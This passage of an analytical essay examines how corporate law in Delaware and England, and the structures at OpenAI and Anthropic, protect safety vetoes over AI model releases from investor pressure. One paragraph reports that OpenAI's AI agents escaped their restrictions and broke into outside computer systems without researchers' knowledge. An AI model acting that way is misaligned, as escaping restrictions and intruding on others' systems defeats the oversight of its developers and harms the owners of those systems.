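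*Corwin v KKR* (2015) gave stockholder approval more legal effect. The stockholders of KKR Financial Holdings had approved its sale to KKR in a legally required vote. The court held that the business judgment rule applies after a fully informed, uncoerced vote of the disinterested stockholders, even when the vote is compulsory. In practice this ends most claims for damages, except claims of waste. The holder of 51 would therefore need a vote that is both fully informed and uncoerced. A notice that failed to mention the committee's refusal would leave the stockholders uninformed.

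English law, following *Beatty*, lets shareholders vote selfishly, but Delaware judges are more suspicious when a controlling stockholder is on both sides of a transaction. The controller's votes don't show that the deal is fair to anyone else, and small investors may fear what the controller will do if they refuse. Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* describe a suit over the separation of Match Group from its controller, IAC. The trial judge dismissed the suit because an independent committee and a majority of the unaffiliated stockholders had approved the deal. The Delaware Supreme Court revived it in 2024 because every member of that committee had to be independent.

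The legislature relaxed the rules in March 2025 by rewriting section 144. A controller's transaction now qualifies for protection if either a disinterested committee or the disinterested stockholders approve it. Only a buyout that takes the company private needs both. If the company relies on the stockholders, it must make the transaction conditional on their vote and win a majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders, which still excludes the controller's votes. The section defines a controller as someone with a majority of the votes, with the right to choose most of the board, or with at least a third of the votes and power over management equivalent to a majority stockholder's. A safety trust that elects most directors could meet that definition.

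A stockholder challenged the new statute. Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits* reported in January 2026 that the Delaware Supreme Court had not yet decided whether the statute unlawfully reduced the Court of Chancery's powers. In June 2026, Laster cited the amended section as current law.

Section 144 may not help the investors much if the stockholder with 51 votes gains from the release only through its shares. Every stockholder then benefits in proportion to its shares, and the majority holder has no separate interest that would disqualify its votes. But if that holder also sells the lab its computing power and expects a large contract to run the new model, it would receive a benefit that the others do not share, and a court might disregard its votes.

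Section 239 of the *Companies Act* would automatically exclude a founder-director's votes, whereas a Delaware judge would ask whether the founder had a material interest in the release or in escaping liability for it. But section 239 would usually count the computing supplier's votes, which a Delaware judge might exclude.

### Public benefit corporations

If the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a board that released a dangerous model might have breached not only the consent clause but also its balancing duty under section 365.

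Section 365 is difficult to use against directors personally. Since 2020, unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest does not act disloyally or in bad faith under the rules on personal liability merely by failing to strike a proper balance. A standard clause protecting directors from damages will therefore usually cover the failure. Only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue under the section.

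The statute used to make a company's public benefit harder to remove. When Delaware created the PBC in 2013, an existing company needed the approval of 90% of the shares in every class, including non-voting shares, to become one. A PBC needed two-thirds of every class to drop or change its stated benefit. In 2015 lawmakers cut the 90% requirement to two-thirds and counted only shares entitled to vote. In 2020 they repealed both supermajority requirements to make the form more attractive to existing companies. The ordinary rule in section 242 now applies, so changing the benefit in a company with 100 votes requires 51 of them instead of 67.

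The repeal also shows why founders should put the threshold in the charter. Laster notes that every Delaware charter includes the *General Corporation Law*, along with any changes the state makes to it. A PBC that had relied on the statutory two-thirds requirement lost that protection in 2020 without a vote by its stockholders, while a PBC that had written the requirement into its charter kept it.

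If the company in the 100-vote example is a PBC, its 75-vote clause protects the consent rule but not the stated benefit. With the board's help, the holder of 51 votes could change the benefit from the safe development of AI to the widest possible access to it. The committee would keep its veto, but directors who wanted to release a model could more easily justify the decision.

### The five resolutions in Delaware

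Assume that the holder of 51 is not a director and gains from the release only through its shares. It proposes the same five resolutions as in England, and all the other investors vote against them.

**Ratifying the release.** The 51 votes probably do not make the release proper. In England the investors must rely on *Salmon* and explain away *Irvine*. In Delaware they can point to section 204, which keeps the original approval requirement in place if the committee's members are directors or stockholders. The charter never required a stockholder vote to release a model, so the holder's 51 votes are not part of the statutory cure. The board would have to start the process, and a judge could refuse to validate a release that the committee had blocked. If the committee consists of outsiders, the result is less certain. Customer contracts are likely to survive in either case, because section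 124 generally prevents anyone from undoing a deal merely because the company lacked the power to make it, and agency law protects third parties who reasonably relied on the company's officers.

**Freeing the directors from liability.** The holder has a better chance of this, as in England. Because the law does not require stockholders to approve the release of a model, their vote is voluntary and can count as ratification under *Gantler*. *Michelson* also lets a majority ratify acts beyond the directors' authority. But a valid English resolution extinguishes the claim, while a Delaware vote mainly brings in the business judgment rule. An investor can still argue that obeying the charter is not a matter of business judgment, especially if the directors knew that the committee had refused.

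**Waiving consent for the next model.** The waiver fails in both places. Section 141(a) makes the directors' power subject to the charter, and the charter gives this decision to the committee. Even 75 votes would not be enough without a board resolution and a filed amendment. Delaware is stricter than England when everybody agrees. The family shareholders in *Cane v Jones* amended their articles by informal unanimous agreement, but a Delaware amendment does not take effect until the company files it. An investor who joined such an agreement might still be unable to complain about it later.

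**A waiver of consent for all future models** fails for the same reasons, and the holder cannot defend it as advance ratification. In *Investors Bancorp* (2017), stockholders had approved a plan that gave directors wide discretion over their own stock awards. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this approval did not ratify the particular awards the directors later chose. A general vote to trust the board with future models would likewise not ratify its later decisions about particular models. Repeated votes after each release are a greater risk to investors, because those who tolerate several may face the defence of acquiescence.

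A holder with 51 votes has too few to delete the clause, and section 242(b)(4) stops the holder from removing the 75-vote requirement first. With 75 votes the deletion passes if the board proposes it. Under English law, the deletion would need the same 75 votes, but the board would not have to propose it.

Delaware also places some limits on how a controller votes for such a change. In *Sears Hometown* (2024), the Court of Chancery held that a controller who uses its votes to alter how a company runs must not harm the company or the minority knowingly or through gross negligence. Under the 2025 law, controllers are no longer liable for damages for carelessness, so they remain liable mainly for disloyalty or bad faith. A holder who sincerely believes that the committee is holding the company back faces little legal risk under that rule, and would face little in England under *Citco*.

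## A nonprofit's veto as the safeguard: OpenAI

A 75-vote clause protects a safety term only as long as enough investors want to keep it. Those investors bought their shares to make money, and they too lose money when the term delays a profitable model. OpenAI instead relies on a nonprofit, which appoints the directors of the company that builds its models and must approve certain changes to that company's charter. A committee of the nonprofit can also stop a release.

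The main argument for this arrangement is that investors cannot outvote the nonprofit. One holder's veto survives whether the others have 51% or 99% of the votes, and issuing new shares to an ally of the majority does not weaken it. The House of Lords upheld a veto of this kind in *Salmon*, and Delaware's section 204 preserves such a veto when a company tries to cure a breach.

It also matters that a charity holds the veto, because its directors have to use it for the charity's purpose and a state attorney general can take them to court if they don't. An investor could use a veto for its own benefit, or agree to a change in return for money. The drawback is that anyone who wants to remove the safeguard now has to persuade only one board.

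### The October 2025 structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The operating agreement put the subsidiary's duty to OpenAI's mission before any obligation to make a profit. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary through another company it wholly owned. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee, described these terms in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

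In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let a public benefit corporation run the business and leave the nonprofit with charitable work in fields such as health care and education. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, and completed a different restructuring on 28 October. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC ("the Group"). Both have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

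According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group when the deal closed. Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. The Foundation would therefore lose an ordinary vote if the others united against it. The Group's charter authorises more than 23 billion shares, as *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports, but the Foundation's control comes from a single class, the Class N common stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the Group's directors.

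The Foundation and the investors can also both remove the Group's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a charter clause that lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The clause gives investors more power to remove directors than Delaware's default rule would.

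If votes matched the stakes at closing, the other holders had 74% of the votes and needed about nine-tenths of them to reach two-thirds of the total. That threshold becomes easier to reach as the Group sells new shares to others. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, but a director who blocked a lucrative product would have reason to worry about the next vote.

### What the Foundation has to approve

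The most detailed public terms are in a memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit's legal name. In return for OpenAI's commitments, the Attorney General agreed not to object to the restructuring. As long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, the Group needs its prior written approval to do any of six things:

- amend the Group's corporate governance guidelines
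- amend the article of the Group's charter that states the mission
- sell the Group's material assets, or agree to a "deemed liquidation event", which in investment contracts usually means a merger or similar change of ownership
- issue more Class N shares
- create or issue shares that vote on the election of directors, apart from some Class B shares
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately

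These approvals block most of the ways a majority might get around the mission. The Foundation can stop a change to the stated benefit, which a holder of 26% could not do under Delaware's default rule. It can also stop the Group from merging into a company with no such mission or giving investors a vote on who becomes a director.

The mission article also requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, in place of a PBC's usual balancing duty. This rule covers the board's own decisions on these issues and anything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides. Because the rule is in the mission article, the Group cannot delete it without the Foundation's approval.

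The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a safety issue. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, warned that OpenAI might classify most business decisions, including when to deploy a model, as unrelated to safety. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not expressly covering decisions such as lobbying. A director could also sincerely believe that releasing a risky model early is good for humanity because it keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. The rule would allow that director to vote for the release, as long as they did not consider the share price.

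### The committee that can stop a release

The SSC started with much less power. In May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that it would make recommendations to the full board, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four leaders. The memorandum refers to a written consent of September 2024 in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority. The committee can now require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

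It remains a committee of the Foundation. Its chair must be a Foundation director who is not on the Group's board but can attend that board's meetings and see its papers. The first chair under the memorandum is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

None of the six approvals covers the release of a model. To cover releases, the memorandum requires the Foundation and the Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. An investor who challenged the contract as an unlawful restriction on the Group's board would have trouble after the *Moelis* decision, particularly after waiting years to sue. But the Foundation and the Group can amend the contract without a shareholder vote, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board.

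OpenAI must promptly send the California Attorney General any material amendment, and must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Outsiders cannot easily judge the scope of that authority because, as Not For Private Gain notes, the September 2024 consent is not public.

Suppose the committee refuses to approve a model and the Group releases it anyway. The investors then vote, with 74% in favour, to ratify the release. Their vote might help the Group's directors if somebody sued them for breach of duty, but it cannot waive the veto, because the right to the committee's approval belongs to the Foundation. The Foundation could sue the Group for breach of contract, replace the Group's directors, waive the veto by approving the release late, or do nothing.

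The board might also overrule its own committee. The Foundation's January 2016 bylaws, filed in California with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), let a majority of the directors in office decide how to appoint and remove committee members. If that rule still applies, a board that wanted a model released could replace the members who objected. The memorandum requires notice of changes to the committee's authority, but not of changes to its membership.

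### Who can give up the Class N shares

The memorandum leaves the decision to give up the Class N shares to the Foundation's board. If the board gave them up, the Foundation would immediately lose all six approvals and its sole right to appoint directors. The Group's board and the holders of a majority of its stock could then delete the rule that safety decisions depend only on the mission. The contract behind the SSC might survive, but the Foundation could no longer choose the directors who were supposed to honour it.

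The Foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the Group, a change to the Group's mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days do not start until the Attorney General has all the material facts. But the Foundation does not need the Attorney General's consent.

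That list does not explicitly mention giving up the Class N shares. Doing so would very probably count as a change of control, though the Foundation's lawyers could argue that a holder who surrenders its own shares is not "consenting" to anything. The list does not cover a decision to let one dangerous model go ahead.

Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority of the directors in office makes a quorum, and a majority of those present can act for the board. The directors are also the nonprofit's only members, so no separate body can overrule them. These bylaws allowed at most seven directors and OpenAI later had eight, so they have since changed, and the majority now required may be different.

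When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the Group's board, and Kolter was the exception. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial firm BNY, would join both boards. In September it announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had advised the US government, would join its own board but would be only a non-voting observer on the Group's. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) instead described him as joining both boards. Unless someone has left, the Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the Group's board.

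If the 2016 rule still applies, six of the eleven make a quorum, and four of those six could vote to give up the Class N shares.

Another of the old bylaws might make that harder. It covered contracts between the nonprofit and any organisation that shared one of its directors. Nobody could challenge such a contract just because the two shared a director if a majority of the disinterested directors had approved it in good faith, knowing the facts, or if it was fair to the nonprofit. If sitting on the Group's board counts as a conflict, Kolter and Christiano are the only disinterested directors. The others would need both their votes, or would have to show that the contract was fair to the nonprofit.

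Christiano's appointment appears to satisfy Delaware's condition that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors not sit on the Group's board. California's narrower wording calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was a director in October 2025, one of the original seven should have left the Group's board by October 2026.

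### Why charity directors cannot forgive a breach

A charity has no shareholders who could forgive its directors. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and an expert witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, testified that nonprofit corporations have no owners and that their boards are responsible for making sure officers fulfil the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra, a California news site.

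Trust law leads to the same conclusion, because a trustee who breaches a trust needs forgiveness from every beneficiary. OpenAI's nonprofit exists for the benefit of all of humanity, so its directors could never get everyone's consent. If they voted to excuse themselves, even unanimously, they would be like trustees forgiving their own breach.

The nonprofit's 2015 charter also "irrevocably" dedicates its property to its charitable purposes and bars any private person from benefiting from its income or assets. Under those terms, a board would find it hard to justify giving the Foundation's rights to investors for nothing.

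The Foundation's directors still have considerable discretion. They can approve a release, settle a dispute with the Group or consent to a change in its charter if they honestly conclude that this serves the mission. A judge would probably hesitate to substitute a different view of how to benefit humanity. The directors breach their duty if they act for the investors instead or never seriously consider the mission. Not For Private Gain therefore proposes that the attorneys general require the SSC to record its reasons for important decisions when it makes them, because reasons written after a lawsuit begins would be much weaker evidence.

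Whether the board could ever lawfully give up control is less clear. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from April 2025, argued that removing the nonprofit's control would violate its directors' duty to the beneficiaries and contradict its charter. The October agreement makes that argument harder to use, because both attorneys general accepted weaker control than the nonprofit had before, and California's memorandum expressly allows for the possibility of the board relinquishing the Class N shares. An attorney general could still argue that a particular surrender served investors rather than the mission.

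The mission can also change. In 2015 the nonprofit's stated purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and to make that technology open source "when applicable". By the April 2025 letter, the purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The memorandum keeps that mission in place "as of the Recapitalization", which may not rule out later changes. The 21-day notice covers only changes to the Group's mission. Property that the nonprofit already holds should remain dedicated to its original purposes, but those purposes are broad enough to permit many decisions about safety.

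### What an attorney general could do

California's Attorney General supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Delaware's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". If the Foundation planned to give up its Class N shares to benefit investors, either Attorney General could ask a court to stop it. Not For Private Gain argues that they could also intervene if the Foundation kept Group directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

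If OpenAI breaks one of its promises in the memorandum, California's Attorney General can sue in San Francisco Superior Court to enforce the agreement, without having to prove that the directors were disloyal to the charity. The Attorney General can also hire experts to review any proposal that requires notice and charge the Foundation for the reasonable cost. The Attorney General's agreement not to object depended on information OpenAI supplied, so OpenAI could lose that protection if the information turned out to be wrong.

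The memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, so the Foundation's board cannot cancel its promises alone, even by a unanimous vote. But a future attorney general who was friendlier to OpenAI, or had other priorities, could agree to end it.

Delaware imposed similar conditions in a Statement of No Objection, including the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors, the mission-only rule and the SSC's power to halt a release. Delaware also requires the Group to use the principles in the OpenAI Charter to carry out its mission, whereas California's memorandum requires the Group to publish them. One of those principles is a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI. But Not For Private Gain points out that the Group's certificate of incorporation omits this promise, so the promise does not legally bind the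 company.

The main weakness of supervision through the Foundation is that it is indirect. An attorney general's authority over charities covers the Foundation's directors but not the Group's. If the Group's board put profit ahead of safety, the attorney general would have to show that the Foundation's directors had breached their own duties by tolerating it. The Foundation does not have to give 21 days' notice of a model release, so the public could be using the model before the attorney general knew of any disagreement.

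### OpenAI's case and its critics

OpenAI presents the structure as a way to raise money without giving up control. OpenAI (2025) argued in a May 2025 letter to California's Attorney General that the nonprofit would both control the PBC and become one of its significant shareholders. When the deal closed, OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation also has a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. OpenAI calls the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today."

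It also defends the overlap between the boards, which it says avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together. This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the Group's meetings learn about a new model sooner than outsiders would. The Foundation also has a right to use the Group's research, models and staff without charge where it reasonably needs them for the mission. A committee without such access might veto the wrong models or approve dangerous ones.

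Not For Private Gain still describes the restructuring as contrary to OpenAI's mission, but calls it a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. It calls the approval rights over safety decisions the most important change. Its main concern is that the directors who serve on both boards owe duties to both organisations. If most of them are loyal mainly to the Group, it argues, the right to appoint the Group's directors will protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft, rather than the public from the company.

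The Foundation has another conflict of interest, because delaying a valuable model would reduce the value of its own shares. The campaign thinks the warrant's deadline could also bias the SSC towards speed.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the nonprofit lost at least $250 billion in value when OpenAI abolished its limits on investors' profits. Mowshowitz finds the safety powers better than expected, with "real teeth", but doubts that anyone will use them because the nonprofit's board is, in Mowshowitz's view, "essentially captured by Altman." Mowshowitz also asks what would happen if Altman wanted the board to relinquish its Class N shares, which one clause allows.

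The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, though only for a few days. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, therefore went too far in calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" on the grounds that it had never imposed its values on the business. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports, from court documents, that the Group's October 2025 bylaws require two-thirds of its non-employee directors to agree before a chief executive can be dismissed. Previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

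If the Group's board consists of the nine shared directors and Altman is the only employee among them, dismissing him takes six of the other eight votes. The Foundation's board could get around this by first replacing the Group's directors. Still, a supermajority provision protects Altman's job, while the only published rule for giving up the Class N shares, from 2016, requires a simple majority.

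Little public evidence shows how the SSC uses its veto. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reported in September that the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra, which OpenAI had deployed the week before. OpenAI was then under scrutiny because its AI agents had escaped their restrictions and broken into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. Kolter had not commented publicly on those incidents.

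Christiano, the committee's new member, is openly worried about AI risk. According to Сизов, he wrote that there was a significant near-term risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. But one member may not be enough, because the 2016 bylaws let committees, like the board, decide by a majority of those present.

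### Plans for a stock market listing

None of the changes reported in 2026 took the Class N shares away from the Foundation, but OpenAI moved towards selling shares to the public. On 8 June it announced that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for an IPO. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) still described the company as "technically under the control of a nonprofit." In November its president, Greg Brockman, expected it to be ready to list in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). On 1 December *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investor interest was lower than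 it expected.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. New shares would reduce its 26% stake without affecting the Class N rights. The Group would generally need the Foundation's approval to sell the public shares that carry a vote on electing directors, but not to sell shares that lack that vote. Other investors would hold a larger stake, so they could more easily reach the two-thirds needed to remove directors.

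The greater risk is that investors offer a higher price if the Foundation gives up its veto. If the Foundation still owned 26%, a 10% increase in a $1.25 trillion valuation would add about $32 billion to its holding. Its directors could argue that giving up the veto served the mission, because the money would do more for humanity than a veto they rarely used. If they gave notice of the deal as a change of control, California's Attorney General would have 21 days to decide whether to challenge that argument in court.

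## A trust protected by supermajority votes: Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation's directors can give up their veto without investors' approval. Anthropic's safeguard is a trust that elects most of the company's directors, and its designers deliberately gave investors a way to correct the trustees. Stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement, but only by a supermajority so large that a holder of 51% would need many more votes from other stockholders.

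### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. That form does not change who picks the directors, and investors with that power can choose people who favour profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the trust as the company's main addition to the form.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has seats for five trustees. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company amended its charter in 2023, at the close of its Series C investment round, to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The stock has no claim on profits, but it gives the trust the right to elect directors. The number of directors it can elect grew in stages. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an AI Lab Watch blog post on the charter, gives the last two stages as two of five directors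 from July 2024 and three of five from November 2024.

The trust took much longer to use the right in full. Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates its first majority to 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan to a board that then had seven seats. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), his seat was still empty on 7 October, which left the trust with three of the six sitting directors. The trust had therefore lost its majority for months because it had not filled the vacancy, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

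When Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. The trustees choose their successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the company's board. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain events, including Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else or a majority of its shares changing hands. Notice doesn't let the trust block these events, but as loops points out, it gives the trust time to act through the directors it elects.

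### Why the designers left a way out

Anthropic called the trust an experiment from the start. In 2023 it expected the trustees to agree on most changes with either the board or the stockholders. If the trustees refused, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make the change anyway, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. Anthropic justified the increase by saying that it would have less need to revise the design as it learned from experience, and that being unable to back out would matter more as the technology grew stronger.

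These reasons conflict a little. If AI is becoming more dangerous, a bad trustee can also do more harm, which is a reason to keep removal fairly easy. A rising threshold is justified only if investors removing good trustees is a bigger danger than bad trustees staying. That seems plausible for a company whose models earn a lot of money, but it is a guess about how people will behave.

Ben & Jerry's shows the risk of giving an independent board power that the owner cannot take back. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. The board later clashed with Unilever over sales in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from the parent company. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do what they liked, however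 much it damaged Unilever, and were very hard to remove. A paper Fortune discussed with Fried treats Anthropic as a better model than OpenAI because a supermajority of investors can end the trust.

OpenAI's history supports this view. Its nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but according to Fortune, nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision. People who have no lawful way to overrule a board may find another way. With a voting threshold, the trustees at least know how much support they need to keep. If the threshold is 85%, they cannot be overruled as long as holders of slightly more than 15% support them.

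A way to override the trust could even protect safety. Trustees who appoint their own successors might come to side with management or lose interest in AI risk, and without an override no outsider could replace them. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the present trust resembles "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Besides Bernanke, its members in October 2026 were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. If Mowshowitz is right, someone should be able to correct the trust. It is less obvious that stockholders should have that power, because they have little financial reason to replace relaxed trustees with strict ones.

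### The fear that investors would use it

AI Lab Watch made the opposing case before Anthropic had published the trust's terms. It argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

An activist fund could buy shares until it and its allies reached the 85% threshold, end the trust, install directors who cared mainly about profit, and sell its shares at a higher price. It could own less than 85% itself if it persuaded enough other shareholders that they too would be richer without the trustees.

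A high threshold protects the trust well from ordinary quarrels, because stockholders rarely agree on anything by such a margin. But holding back a very profitable model costs all of them money at the same time, in proportion to their shares. The trustees would need the remaining 15% to stay loyal when doing so would cost those stockholders the most money.

### The thresholds before the offering

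The earlier charter defined a "Transfer Approval Threshold" for changes to the Class T terms, which stockholders could meet in either of two ways. Both became harder one year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026) dates that right to November 2024, so the stricter rules applied from November 2025.

| | One vote of all eligible stock | Separate votes by group |
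|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | 75% of the voting power | Majorities of the founders' shares and of the preferred stock |
| From November 2025 | 85% of the voting power | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |

Stockholders could use either route, but the second required every group to approve. The first route excluded Class T stock and non-voting preferred stock, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026). Investors therefore could not count their non-voting stock toward the 75% or 85% threshold.

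Suppose the company had 100 eligible votes. The founders had 20, other holders of common stock had 30, Series A investors had 10 and the other preferred investors had 40. If everyone except the founders voted to change the trust, the change would have had 80 votes. That would have been enough in October 2025 but not in December.

The second route needed far fewer votes. From November 2025, 50 would have been enough: 15 of the founders' 20, 5 from Series A and 30 from the other preferred investors. Employees who held common stock had no say in this route unless they were founders. The founders could block it if holders of more than 5 of their votes refused. The 85% figure that people usually quote applied only to the other route, which was the harder one if founders and investors agreed.

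AI Lab Watch reports that changing the charter's article on Class T, or its article on amendments, required the votes of at least 75% of the directors as well as meeting the Transfer Approval Threshold. On a board of five, four directors had to agree, including at least two of the three elected by the trust. On a board of seven, six would have to agree, including at least three of the trust's four. The directors elected by the trust may disagree with the trustees, but the trustees can remove them.

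The trust's class vote under Delaware law also protected it. Even stockholders with 85% of the votes could not, by those votes alone, remove the trust's right to elect directors if the trustees objected. They would also need a power under the trust agreement, perhaps to rewrite the trust's terms or replace the trustees.

The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 fits that explanation. It contained no clause that let other stockholders override the trust, according to loops. Holders could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was private at the time.

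### Five classes of stock

Anthropic planned to go public with a different distribution of votes. In September 2026 it asked its stockholders to give the seven co-founders collective control of most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October, set out five classes of common stock:

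- **Class A** is the stock that the public can buy. Each share has one vote.
- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on "matters submitted to stockholders generally" and no claim on profits.
- **Class T** is also a single share. It lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it has no general vote.
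- **Class E** goes to employees other than the co-founders. It has no claim on profits, and its holders vote only on "certain limited matters".
- **Class N** gives its holders the same financial rights as Class A but no votes, except where the law requires one. Its holders are mostly business partners.

Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote, however many exist. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the filing includes a warning that buyers of these shares generally "will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. Issuing more stock does not dilute the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and they can do so without losing their say over how that 50.1% is voted.

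Most of the founders have to agree on how to vote the Class F share, though. If they don't, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so the public in effect decides. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left in the founders' company for 90 days. Lichtenberg notes that the trust's share has no expiry date, so it could outlast the founders' control by decades.

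The new structure partly addresses the worry about activist investors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, excluding some extra shares the underwriters could buy. Both hold Class N stock, which gives them no general vote. However, Class N stock generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so if Amazon sold its stake to pension funds, those funds could vote the shares.

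The offering closed on 20 November 2026, at $83 a share. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing earlier that month had added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. The final prospectus kept the founders' 50.1% and the trust's board majority. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders can choose all three, and the trust elects the other four. But Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. If that approval were withheld, the trust could fill only three seats, the same number as the founders.

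### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as one of its ten main points that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is correct, the old safeguard has changed a good deal. The threat to the trust would now come from the founders, who would need the employees' support to overrule it, rather than from outside investors.

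The share classes make this reading plausible. Class E excludes the co-founders, so employees vote separately from them. A company has little reason to create a voting class with no financial rights unless it wants that group's consent to something specific. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employees' stock would carry tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. A dispute between the founders and the trust could be one of those issues.

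But the description on the front of the S-1 does not establish whether "certain limited matters" include abolishing the trust or only some narrower question, such as a change to Class E itself. The founders' majority of the general vote does not show that they can change the trust either, since the trust's right to elect directors comes from a different class. The operative terms are in the exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists five charter and bylaw documents (exhibits 3.1 to 3.5) and the trust and founder agreements (exhibits 99.1 and 99.2).

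Three clauses would decide the matter: whatever clause in the trust agreement lets people other than the trustees amend or end it, the charter's list of matters on which Class E votes, and the definition of the vote required, including whether it counts Class F. If the override is part of the Class T share's terms, stockholders who use it are probably not amending the charter, so the trust could not block them with a class vote.

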